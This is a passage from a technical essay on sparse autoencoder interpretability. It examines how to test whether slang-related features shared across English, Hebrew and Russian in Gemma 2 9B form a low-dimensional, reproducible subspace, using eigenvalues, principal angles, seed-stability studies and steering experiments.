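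A soft-frozen decoder would be less useful here. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 along a direction it shares with other vectors, which allows pairwise cosines of about 0.36. With a strictly frozen decoder, a core with a mean cosine near zero would indicate that training had brought the slang study's vectors together. The unshared slang features would still be needed to tell whether this was related to the features being shared across languages.

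## Testing whether the shared features span few dimensions

People who call a set of features a subspace usually mean that a few directions can describe all of them. The mean pairwise cosine does not measure this, because the core features could be closer together than every reference set and still span ten dimensions.

The number of dimensions matters to anyone who wants to remove a concept by deleting its subspace. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, deleted directions associated with unsafe content from the text embeddings that guide image generators. The more dimensions they deleted, the more they distorted harmless terms on related subjects, such as combat sports and medical emergencies.

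### Eigenvalues of the cosine matrix

The cosines of n unit vectors fit in an n × n matrix G, with Gᵢⱼ = dᵢ·dⱼ and ones on the diagonal. For the earlier vectors u = (1, 0, 0), v = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and w = (0, 1, 0), it is

| | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| v | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| w | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

An *eigenvalue* of G is a number λ for which Ga = λa for some nonzero vector a. The largest eigenvalue is the most total squared length that the vectors can have along any one axis. Each later eigenvalue is the most they can have along an axis at right angles to all the earlier ones. For u, v and w, the eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0. The first axis is the direction of v, along which the three vectors have squared components of 0.64, 1 and 0.36. The last eigenvalue is zero because all three vectors lie on the floor. For any n unit vectors, the eigenvalues add up to n.

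The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the exact dimension of the span. This is no help with real decoder vectors, because small random components make nearly every eigenvalue nonzero. Two softer counts are more useful. With pᵢ = λᵢ/n, they are

effective rank = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ))

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

The effective rank and the participation ratio both equal k if k eigenvalues are the same and the rest are zero. The participation ratio gives more weight to the large eigenvalues, so it never exceeds the effective rank. For u, v and w, the effective rank is 1.9 and the participation ratio is 1.8. The vectors (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4), scaled to length one, have eigenvalues of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so their effective rank is 2.4 and their participation ratio is 2.0. By both measures, they are spread over more dimensions than u, v and w, even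 though they are slightly closer together.

The sum of the squared eigenvalues of G equals the sum of its squared entries, so the participation ratio is n/(1 + (n − 1)q), where q is the mean *squared* cosine over all pairs. A paper that reports q alongside the ordinary mean cosine therefore gives readers a measure of dimension.

Effective rank comes in two versions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* computes the entropy from normalized eigenvalues, as above, but for a matrix of how features fire together. Other work uses singular values, which for decoder vectors are the square roots of the eigenvalues above. Taking square roots makes the values more even, so this version gives a higher effective rank for the same vectors, and a paper needs to state which version it uses.

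An effective rank is also hard to interpret without the number of vectors it was computed from. Park and colleagues wrote 30 unsafe terms for each of seven categories, such as harassment and violence. A single category had an effective rank of about 22. The maximum for 30 terms is 30, so 22 is not compact, even though each embedding has hundreds of entries. The pooled categories had an effective rank of 187, so pooling did not reveal a small set of directions common to all unsafe content.

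### What a mean cosine of 0.152 allows

Kialy and colleagues describe the core's geometry with average cosines rather than eigenvalues. Their average still limits what the eigenvalues can be, though the arithmetic below is not from the slang study.

The sum of the ten layer-20 decoder vectors has a squared length of 10 + 90 × 0.152, or 23.7, because it includes ten squared lengths of 1 and counts each of the 45 pairwise cosines, which average 0.152, twice. The largest eigenvalue is at least a tenth of this, or 2.37, so one direction carries at least about 24% of the total squared length, compared with 10% for ten orthogonal vectors.

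If all 45 cosines are equal, the other nine eigenvalues are 0.848 each, and the effective rank is 9.2. No other arrangement with the same mean has a higher one, because this arrangement has the smallest possible first eigenvalue and spreads the remainder evenly. The mean does not tell us how much lower the effective rank might be:

| Arrangement | Mean cosine | Effective rank, eigenvalues | Effective rank, singular values | Participation ratio |
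|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten orthogonal vectors | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten equally close | 0.152 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Two separate groups of five | 0.152 | 8.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Five close, five unrelated | 0.152 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Five along one direction, five along another, 122 degrees apart | 0.152 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Seven evenly spaced on a circle | −0.167 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The four arrangements with a mean of 0.152 would all have the same island score of 7.8, assuming the same average cosine with random features. So a set with a high island score could fill nearly all its dimensions or lie in a plane. The planar arrangement is unlikely for slang features, since it needs 25 pairs with a cosine of about −0.53, but the other three are plausible.

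In the equally close case, capturing 90% of the total squared length takes nine perpendicular axes, so few people would call the set low-dimensional. Ten random directions in this space would have an effective rank above 9.9, so a value of 9.2 could be clearly different from chance and still close to the maximum. The same applies to layer 9, where nine vectors with a mean cosine of 0.065 can have an effective rank of up to 8.9.

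Researchers often subtract the average vector before looking for the main axes, as in *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. For ten equally close vectors, this removes the one direction they share and leaves nine equal eigenvalues. The effective rank is then nine, the highest possible for ten centred vectors. Even if the true core doesn't look like this, researchers should report whether they centred the vectors, because centring can hide the set's only structure.

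Anyone can compute the actual eigenvalues from the public decoder vectors alone. Interpreting the resulting effective rank would require the same reference sets needed for the mean cosine, especially the unshared slang features.

### Vectors that span a plane without being close

The idealized weekday circle, with seven evenly spaced unit vectors, has two eigenvalues of 3.5 and five of zero. Its island score would be negative, because the mean pairwise cosine is −1/6.

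In a toy experiment, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* trained small SAEs on points from a circle, and an SAE with ten features learned something like this. It spread its decoder vectors around the circle and used only a few of them for each point. If the spacing were perfectly even, the mean pairwise cosine would be −1/9, the lowest value possible for ten unit vectors.

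The same paper found weekday features in real models by clustering decoder vectors on their cosines. This can work even though vectors on a circle aren't close on average, because the clustering can connect distant vectors through their neighbours. For Mistral 7B, the paper linked each of the SAE's 65,536 features to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. In a circle of seven evenly spaced vectors, neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, so all their links remain and the whole circle becomes one cluster, even though vectors on opposite sides have a cosine of −0.90. A cut-off of 0.65 would remove all these links. The real weekday cluster also depended on the cut-off and was identifiable only at intermediate values.

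The clustering only supplied candidate features. To see the circle, the researchers ran the SAE on text, kept only the contributions of the features in the cluster, and applied PCA to the resulting vectors. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first was an "intensity" direction that determined the circle's radius, so the paper describes the overall shape as a cone.

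Such a common direction changes the result of a closeness test. Suppose seven vectors each have half their squared length along a common direction, and their remaining components are evenly spaced around a circle perpendicular to it. Their mean pairwise cosine is 0.42 and they span three dimensions, so they would pass tests of both closeness and low dimension. If the common direction had only a seventh of the squared length, the mean cosine would be zero, but the vectors would still span three dimensions.

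A plane can also contain two unrelated concepts. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* therefore calls a multi-dimensional feature *reducible* if a change of axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, for example, but a day's position on the weekday circle can't be split into two independent coordinates. The paper ranked 1,000 clusters from GPT-2 by approximate measures of irreducibility, and weekdays came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th.

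Such clusters seem to be rare, or at least hard to recognize. The researchers inspected by hand roughly 2,000 of about 2,700 clusters in Mistral 7B, and only weekdays and months were clearly interesting. Ten features with a common theme therefore may not form one multi-dimensional concept.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* avoids the clustering step by training an SAE whose units are small subspaces instead of single vectors. In Mistral 7B, one unit contained all twelve months, arranged in a ring in calendar order.

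### Weighting the vectors by how the features fire

The eigenvalues of G treat all decoder vectors alike, whether a feature fires constantly or almost never. To describe the directions that the features actually contribute to the model's activations, we need their firing strengths too. On input x, a set of n features contributes

s(x) = h₁(x)d₁ + … + hₙ(x)dₙ

The weighted version uses the eigenvalues of the average of s(x)s(x)ᵀ over inputs, which equals the sum over all i and j of

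E[hᵢhⱼ] · dᵢdⱼᵀ

The formulas for effective rank and participation ratio are the same, but pᵢ is now each eigenvalue's share of the total. The unweighted calculation is the special case in which no two features fire together and all features have the same average squared strength.

Joint firing can reduce the effective rank, just as similar directions can. If ten orthogonal decoder vectors have equal average squared strengths and every pair of features has an activation similarity of 0.5, one eigenvalue is 11 times as large as each of the other nine, and the effective rank falls from 10 to 5.3. If the features always fire in fixed proportion, it falls to 1. Weighting can also increase the effective rank. If nine vectors lie on one line and a tenth is at a right angle to it, the unweighted effective rank is 1.4, but it rises to 2 if the tenth feature contributes as much squared length as the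 other nine together.

This matters for the slang study because its core features fire together. Features 35440, 33236 and 93521 fire on 59.9%, 45.9% and 40.7% of English slang tokens. These percentages add to 146.5%, so at least 23% of the tokens must activate at least two of the features. The weighted effective rank could well be much lower than 9.2, and it may differ between languages. Calculating it requires the firing strengths on the study's sentences, which Kialy and colleagues share on request.

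Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped features of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B that often fire on the same tokens. They measured this overlap with the Jaccard index and discarded weak links until no group had more than 200 features. They then applied PCA to the firing strengths within each group. This method uses E[hᵢhⱼ] but not the decoder vectors, so it treats those vectors as if they were all orthogonal.

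One of their clusters, which fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts, shows how the combined contribution of several features can lie along a single line. One feature, the "hub", is active throughout, and others respond to "some of" and "all of". The "some" feature is stronger in "many of", and the "all" feature is stronger in "almost all of". As the amount grows, the "some" feature weakens and the "all" feature strengthens. If the two trade off at a steady rate and the hub stays constant, the cluster's contribution moves along a straight line, even though it uses three decoder vectors.

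Their weekday cluster from the first layer of GPT-2 Small shows what goes wrong without the decoder vectors. It has seven features that each fire on one day, and a hub that mainly signals that a word has no space before it. The days form rings in calendar order in a plot of the second and third principal components.

A ring in such a plot does not show that the cluster has only two dimensions. If the seven day features fired equally often and equally strongly, and never on another feature's day, their firing strengths would vary equally in six dimensions. Those strengths would not place Tuesday closer to Monday than to any other day, so the calendar order presumably comes from weaker firing on other days. If the seven decoder vectors were evenly spaced on a circle, the same firings in this idealized case would produce activations that vary in two dimensions rather than six.

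Grouping features that fire together can also miss relevant ones. Clarke and colleagues found a cluster for the number words "two" to "ten" in Gemma 2 2B that lacked a feature for "one". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on activations, to detect all ten words. The feature for "one" rarely fired with other number features, but it was closer to the probe's direction than the features in the cluster were. A search by cosine similarity would have been more likely to find it.

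Clarke and colleagues also found that co-firing clusters became smaller and less common as SAEs grew. The slang study's SAEs are eight times the size of the Gemma SAEs in which they found these clusters, so joint firing might generally be weaker in the slang study. But the figures for the three English features show that joint firing is not negligible in the core.

The choice of SAE also matters. *From Flat to Hierarchical* compared standard SAEs for vision models with one that picks features in sequence, subtracting each feature's contribution before choosing the next. The sequential SAE's directions overlapped more across the whole dictionary but less among features that fired together on an input, so the dictionary's geometry was a poor guide to the geometry of the features in use.

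A weighted dimension is specific to the collection of inputs used to measure it. *Spokes, not a Ring* gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that combined seven weekdays with 22 clock times. The largest component of the activations almost entirely tracked the time, and the second and third components formed the weekday plane. If every sentence had mentioned the same time, the time component would have had little variation to capture. The slang sentences also vary in topic and mood, and some of the core's dimensions could reflect that variation.

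### Comparing the languages' own subspaces

Languages could share a subspace even if no features recur across their lists. English and Hebrew, for example, might use different features whose decoder vectors span much the same directions. One can test this by building a separate subspace for each language and measuring the angles between the subspaces.

The first *principal angle* between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The floor and a wall of a room have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees, since they meet in a line and are otherwise perpendicular. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of V are the same for the other, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal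 angles.

*Projector overlap* summarizes the k angles between two k-dimensional subspaces:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for completely perpendicular ones. For random k-dimensional subspaces in d dimensions, the expected overlap is k/d, because a random unit vector's squared component averages 1/d along each of k perpendicular directions. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of Gemma 2 9B's activation space would have an overlap of about 0.003.

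Park and colleagues use the average of the principal angles instead, which can hide a single shared direction. If two ten-dimensional subspaces share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their mean principal angle is 81 degrees and their overlap is only 0.1. Printing all the angles reveals the shared direction.

Comparing the spans of the slang study's three top-100 lists would mostly count the shared features again. At layer 20, English and Hebrew share 15 features, English and Russian 21, and Hebrew and Russian 24. If each list spans 100 dimensions, these shared features alone make the overlaps at least 0.15, 0.21 and 0.24, while random subspaces would give 0.028.

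Leaving out every feature that appears on more than one list would be more informative. That leaves 74 features for English, 71 for Hebrew and 65 for Russian. Because the subspaces then differ in dimension, one can divide by the smaller dimension when computing overlap, which makes the expected overlap for random directions the larger dimension divided by d. For English and Hebrew this is 74/3,584, or 0.021. One fully shared direction would raise the overlap by only about 0.014, but it would be easy to see in the angles between the subspaces. The smallest angle between two random subspaces of this size is about 74 degrees, so an angle of 20 degrees would be strong evidence that the two languages share a direction even where they share no feature.

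Random subspaces are again too weak a baseline. The core's cosines with random features suggest that the layer-20 dictionary behaves like random directions in about 1,700 dimensions, which would roughly double the expected overlap. Features matched on firing frequency would be a better baseline.

Small samples can also reduce the measured overlap. Park and colleagues estimated two subspaces for the same category from separate samples of its terms, and found large angles between them when the samples were small. Splitting one language's data in half, as with the ranked lists, would show how large an angle sampling alone produces. That angle could be considerable in Russian, which has only 15 target words to divide.

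Park and colleagues also compared their unsafe categories with two controls, one made up of unrelated harmless categories and the other of groups of dog breeds, which should share a structure. The angles between unsafe categories resembled those between the unrelated ones. For slang, the unrelated control could be features for a different contrast in each language, such as mood in Hebrew and slang in English. The related control could be two sets of English slang words.

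Their transfer test would work well with three languages. They estimated a subspace from six unsafe categories and measured the average share of each term's squared length inside it. They then divided the share for terms from the seventh category by the share for the other six. A ratio near 1 would mean that the subspace covers new content about as well as the content it came from. The actual ratios stayed far below 1, even when they gave the subspace more dimensions. For slang, one could fit the subspace to English and Hebrew features and test it on features found only in the Russian list. If it covered them much better than it covered equally active Russian features unrelated to slang, that would be good evidence for a subspace that extends beyond the ten recurring features.

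## Repeating the test with another training run or model

All the measurements of the slang core so far come from one SAE per layer. An SAE starts training from random values set by a *seed*, and a different seed can lead to a different dictionary for the same activations. If a second SAE for layer 20 had no comparable core, the first core would reflect its training run more than it reflects Gemma 2 9B.

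### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. Feature numbers don't correspond across separately trained SAEs, so they paired the features one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

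For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features. For Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

The slang study's SAEs are as large as the Llama SAEs. If each of the ten core features had a 30% chance of reappearing in a second SAE, about three would reappear. But the chance depends heavily on the kind of SAE and on the feature.

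Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often individual features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, differing only in seed. Each had 16,384 features, 64 of which fire on any given token. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's decoder vector. They called a feature *stable* if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and *unstable* if it reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

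The same test on other types of SAE gave quite different results:

| How the SAE limits firing | Features firing per token | Unstable | Stable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total firing strength | 62 | 0.3% | 81.0% | 0.833 |
| Only the top k features fire | 64 | 9.8% | 52.2% | 0.892 |
| Learned threshold per feature | 58 | 3.4% | 62.0% | 0.884 |

Gemma Scope also uses learned thresholds, but Gerasimov and colleagues trained their version with an additional penalty on firing strength, which may explain some of its stability. In top-k SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, 48% to 68% of features were stable and at most 4.2% were unstable, depending on the layer and the dictionary size. So perhaps half or more of the slang core would reappear in nearly every new SAE. The figure could be lower for a dictionary of 131,072 features, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger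 SAEs.

Unstable features also contribute less to the model's output. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many respond to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable features and in 11% of those for stable ones. A core feature that responds to many different slang words is therefore more likely to reappear than one that mostly detects a few letters.

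A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues gives some reason to take stability seriously. When they repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic explanations could still score well, so explanations alone would not have shown that the model was untrained.

### A space can return without its features

The unstable features shared some structure across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues took equal-sized sets of stable and unstable decoder vectors, computed each set's effective rank from its singular values, and divided it by GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The result was 0.59 to 0.65 for the unstable sets and 0.80 to 0.81 for the stable ones. They then took the main directions of the unstable vectors in one SAE and measured how much of the squared length of another SAE's unstable vectors lay along them. The main directions from one SAE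 fitted the unstable vectors from the others well.

In the slang study, the same features recur across languages, but we don't know whether they form a coherent space. Here, the space recurs across SAEs even though its individual features do not. A second SAE could therefore lack most of the ten core features and still cover the same part of the activation space.

A feature-by-feature comparison can miss that two SAEs share the same subspace. Suppose the core in one SAE consists of ten orthogonal vectors, and ten orthogonal vectors in another SAE span the same ten dimensions in a random orientation. The projector overlap is 1, the highest possible, but each core feature has only about an 8% chance of having a cosine of 0.7 or more with at least one of the other ten vectors.

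The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the phrase "reproducible subspaces" suggests. An effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 corresponds to about 450 to 500 dimensions, more than half the space. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain 59% of a vector's squared length on average. Decoder vectors are also concentrated along some axes more than others, so the main directions of almost any large set of features might transfer fairly well to another SAE. A stricter test would check whether the main directions of one SAE's unstable features capture another SAE's unstable features better than they capture its stable ones.

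Another of their results comes closer to that test. A linear classifier trained to recognize unstable features from their decoder vectors worked almost as well on a different SAE as on the one it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it found with the share of features it labeled unstable that really were, reached about 0.73 out of 1. The unstable features therefore seem to occupy a characteristic region, although a large one.

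Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAE training may not favor one set of directions within such a region over another. They illustrate this with synthetic 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known vectors, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, even though the spaces those features spanned were more similar than expected by chance.

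The SAEs may have learned different directions within the same plane, but that can't fully explain the low rate. A cosine of at least 0.7 means an angle of up to 46 degrees on either side, which covers a quarter of all the directions in a plane. If another SAE had five features pointing in random directions within the plane, at least one would match a given direction about 77% of the time. Either the SAEs had very few features in the plane, or their vectors pointed partly out of it. In a space with more dimensions, learning different directions would explain a low rate much better, because random directions there are rarely close to one another.

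### When agreement between SAEs means something

Agreement between dictionaries also needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. For any vector in GPT-2's activation space, the closest of 16,384 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with it, so two unrelated dictionaries would have an average best cosine well above zero. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports every stability score alongside the score for random dictionaries. When training used little compute and a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of the random score. Longer training made the decoder vectors more similar between dictionaries, but agreement on when the features fired and what they did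 lagged behind.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar delay when they compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already fairly close to the reference at 5 million. A second SAE might therefore lack the slang core only because most of its features haven't settled yet. But more training doesn't remove all the disagreement. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% even with 10 billion tokens.

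Agreement between runs also doesn't guarantee that SAEs have found the model's real features, because every run can make the same kind of mistake. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Every run reconstructed the data almost perfectly and reached the same kind of solution, but the median best cosine between learned and true vectors was only 0.5 to 0.7.

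In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features with closer neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to return. They had expected the opposite, since an SAE could divide a crowded region in many ways. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M and measured a feature's *crowding* as its mean cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In pairs of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. Using firing frequency instead identified the stable feature only 61% of the time.

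Crowded features might be more likely to match by accident. Lim and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the other SAE's dictionary, which preserves the angles inside it but destroys any correspondence with the first. After the rotation, crowding predicted the best matches no better than chance. They also found that the firing strengths of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of a feature and its second-best match were almost uncorrelated.

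This result is compatible with the lower effective rank of unstable features in GPT-2. Crowding depends on a feature's ten nearest neighbours, while effective rank depends on the whole set. More than a thousand vectors can share 450 dimensions without any having close neighbours.

In the slang study, closeness and reproducibility are not independent evidence, because core features with close neighbours are more likely to reappear in a new SAE, regardless of what they respond to. A researcher who finds the core in five new SAEs should check whether features with equally close neighbours but no link to slang reappear just as often.

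Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the training data in the same order across seeds. This probably makes their SAEs agree more than SAEs from fully independent runs would.

### Why another model is harder

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model share an activation space, so cosines between their decoder vectors are meaningful. Different models have different activation spaces, so cosines between their decoder vectors aren't meaningful, and they aren't even defined if the spaces differ in dimension, as they do for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

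Even when two models have the same width, their directions may not be directly comparable. If you rotated all the activations in a model's residual stream and adjusted every weight that reads or writes them to match, the model would produce exactly the same output. Training doesn't generally favor one orientation over another, so two models could represent slang in the same way and still have slang directions at right angles to each other.

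McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, shows the practical effect with nine versions of Pythia-70M, each trained from a different seed. He trained an SAE on one version and applied it to the others. In the later layers, its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. He then ran the same text through both models and found the rotation R that best maps one set of activations onto the other:

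R = the rotation that minimizes ‖A₂R − A₁‖²

Corresponding rows of A₁ and A₂ are the two models' activations for the same token, after subtracting the average. The same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance when this rotation was applied first.

The improvement in reconstruction is limited evidence that individual features carry over between models. In a smaller test model, McCann's SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation that only aligns the covariances of two models could therefore restore most of the reconstruction, even if their features differed. The firing patterns are better evidence. The average correlation between a feature's firing strengths on the two Pythia models rose from less than 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Some features clearly carry over after a rotation,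 but many do not.

McCann's claim that models' spaces have random orientations relative to each other is hard to reconcile with one of his figures. Before any rotation, decoder vectors from separately trained models had an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in most layers. Random orientations should give an average of about 0.16 for dictionaries of this size. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same random decoder vectors and moved little, since their training text was only 65,536 tokens long. Whatever the cause, a high raw cosine between two models' decoder vectors is poor evidence that the models share a feature. In his own summary, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann asks for scrutiny of the claim that the rotations are random and notes that nobody has tested the account on models above 10 billion parameters.

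### Comparing arrangements instead of directions

The alternative is to compare how features are arranged relative to one another, which rotation doesn't change. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose firing correlated with it most strongly on the same text, then applied two measures to the paired decoder vectors.

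The first, *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), computes the distance between every two features within each model and correlates the two sets of distances. For vectors of length one, distance depends only on the cosine, so with ten slang features matched across the models, RSA would in effect check whether the pairs of features with the highest cosines in one model also have the highest cosines in the other. The second, SVCCA, reduces each set of vectors to its main directions and finds the combinations of them that correlate best across the two models.

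Lan and colleagues also compared *semantic subspaces*, groups of features that respond to words from one category, such as emotions. As null comparisons, they shuffled the pairs within a category to test whether the match between individual features matters, and replaced the category with random features to test whether any two groups of the same size would look equally similar.

Lan and colleagues found high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models, and notable similarity for semantic subspaces. These results apply to features with a recognizable partner. The researchers kept only feature pairs that shared a word among their most activating tokens and removed features for punctuation and spaces, which raised the scores considerably.

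RSA is the only one of the two measures that would suit a core of ten features. Ten vectors span at most nine dimensions after their average is subtracted, so unless SVCCA first discards some of those dimensions, it gives a perfect correlation for any pairing of ten features with ten others, even a shuffled one.

### Repeating the slang study

A repeat of the slang study could go as follows:

1. Train at least five SAEs of the original type and size on layer 20, with different seeds and different data orders. Other Gemma Scope SAEs are a poor substitute. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection used the same seed, so two of them might agree partly because of how they started.
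2. Measure what share of all features match between the new SAEs, and continue training until it stops rising.
3. In each SAE, rank the features again for English, Hebrew and Russian with the same score and cut-off, and take whatever core results. Shuffle the labels separately for each SAE to find out how large a core chance would produce.
4. Compute the mean pairwise cosine and effective rank of each core, and compare them with reference sets from the same SAE.
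5. Compare the spans of the cores.

For the last step, let P be the projection onto the span of the core in SAE A, and let e₁ to eₘ be the core's decoder vectors in SAE B. The share of core B that lies within the span of core A is

(|Pe₁|² + |Pe₂|² + … + |Peₘ|²) / m

This measure works even if one SAE has a core of seven features and another a core of twelve. The same share, computed for SAE B's unshared slang features, is a better baseline than random directions. If the span of core A contained 60% of core B but also 55% of those unshared features, the region would be reproducible but would have little to do with which features recur across languages.

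Reporting the results for every SAE is better than reporting only the average. If the mean pairwise cosine varied between 0.13 and 0.17 across five SAEs, that would support the original value of 0.152, while a range from 0.02 to 0.16 would suggest that the first SAE's value was unusually high. Five SAEs also give ten pairs of spans to compare, but each SAE is in four of those pairs, so the ten results aren't independent.

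The first four steps work for another model without any rotation, because cosines and eigenvalues within one dictionary don't depend on its orientation. Comparing the spans across two models of the same width requires a rotation, which is best fitted on ordinary text without the slang sentences. Otherwise the fit itself could help align the two cores.

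## Testing whether the shared directions change the model's output

The slang core could reappear in every new SAE without affecting what the model writes. Testing for an effect requires changing the model's activations and observing the output, as Kialy and colleagues did in their steering experiment.

### Steering with the average of the core

Kialy and colleagues used the average of the core's decoder vectors, rescaled to length one:

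v = (d₁ + … + dₙ) / |d₁ + … + dₙ|

At every generated token, they replaced the activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A positive α should make the text less formal, and a negative α more formal.

The model completed 20 sentence openings, such as "I think that", in each of nine languages and at six strengths from −150 to 100. The languages were the three source languages plus German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic, which played no part in selecting the core. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of the 1,080 completions from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal).

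At layer 20, the correlation between steering strength and formality ranged from −0.33 to −0.51 across the nine languages. Strength therefore accounts for roughly 11% to 26% of the variance in formality, a moderate effect. Strikingly, the effect appears even in languages that didn't contribute to the core.

As a control, Kialy and colleagues built steering vectors from five random sets of ten features and tested them in English and German at strengths of −150, 0 and 150. The average correlations were 0.01 in English and −0.06 in German. Over the same strengths, the core's vector lowered average formality from 0.62 to 0.17 in English and from 0.66 to 0.21 in German. So adding just any vector of that length doesn't produce the effect.

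GPT-4o-mini's ratings are noisy. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.62 across 120 completions in four languages, with 0.80 in German, 0.77 in English, 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Errors unrelated to steering strength would weaken the measured correlations, so they can't explain the result.

Errors that grow with steering strength could produce the correlations. About 10% of completions switched to another language, nearly always English, and switching was more common at positive strengths. If GPT-4o-mini rates an English completion of a Thai sentence as informal, the switch looks like successful steering. The random-vector control doesn't rule this out for Thai or Amharic because it covered only English and German. Recomputing the correlations without the completions that switched would help check this.

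### Closer vectors did not steer better

If closeness made a steering vector more effective, the layer-20 core should steer better than the layer-9 core, whose vectors are less close. The published correlations go the other way:

| Steering vector | Layer | Strengths | Languages steered | Correlation with formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 20 | Six, −150 to 100 | All nine | −0.33 to −0.51 |
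| Core | 20 | −150, 0, 150 | English, German | −0.79, −0.74 |
| Core | 9 | Presumably the same six | English, Hebrew, Russian | −0.62 to −0.64 |
| Two-language features | 9 | Not stated | The third language | −0.63 to −0.70 |
| Two-language features | 20 | Not stated | The third language | −0.72 to −0.77 |

These correlations are only comparable if the strengths match. Suppose formality falls by a fixed amount b per unit of strength and also varies for unrelated reasons with standard deviation σ. If the strengths have standard deviation s, the correlation is

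r = −bs / √(b²s² + σ²)

A wider range of strengths gives a stronger correlation even if the model responds in the same way. The standard deviation is 85 for the six strengths and 122 for the three, so the English correlation of −0.79 over three strengths would be about −0.67 over six. That is still stronger than any correlation measured over six strengths, perhaps because the effect grows near 150, outside the range in which Kialy and colleagues expect coherent text.

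A more serious problem with comparing the layers is that the layer-9 and two-language correlations match those in the study's earlier version to three decimal places, even though that version used 28 prompts in Hebrew and Russian instead of 20. New runs would be very unlikely to reproduce them exactly, so these figures probably come from the older experiments. In the earlier version, the layer-20 core gave correlations of −0.70 to −0.74 in the three source languages, stronger than layer 9. The apparent advantage of layer 9 could therefore come from comparing old results with new ones.

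Even if the result is real, it wouldn't be paradoxical. Kialy and colleagues distinguish how close the vectors are geometrically from how well they steer the model. Rescaling gives every steering vector the same length, so a scattered core pushes the activation just as far as a compact one. The same push may also be larger relative to the activation at layer 9, because activations usually grow with depth, and it passes through more layers before the output. A fairer comparison would set each steering strength as a percentage of the typical activation length at that layer.

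Kialy and colleagues also tested whether a feature has to recur in all three languages to be useful for steering. For each language, they took the features in the top 20 of both other languages and removed any that were also in that language's own top 20. The remaining two-language features still steered the language they had left out.

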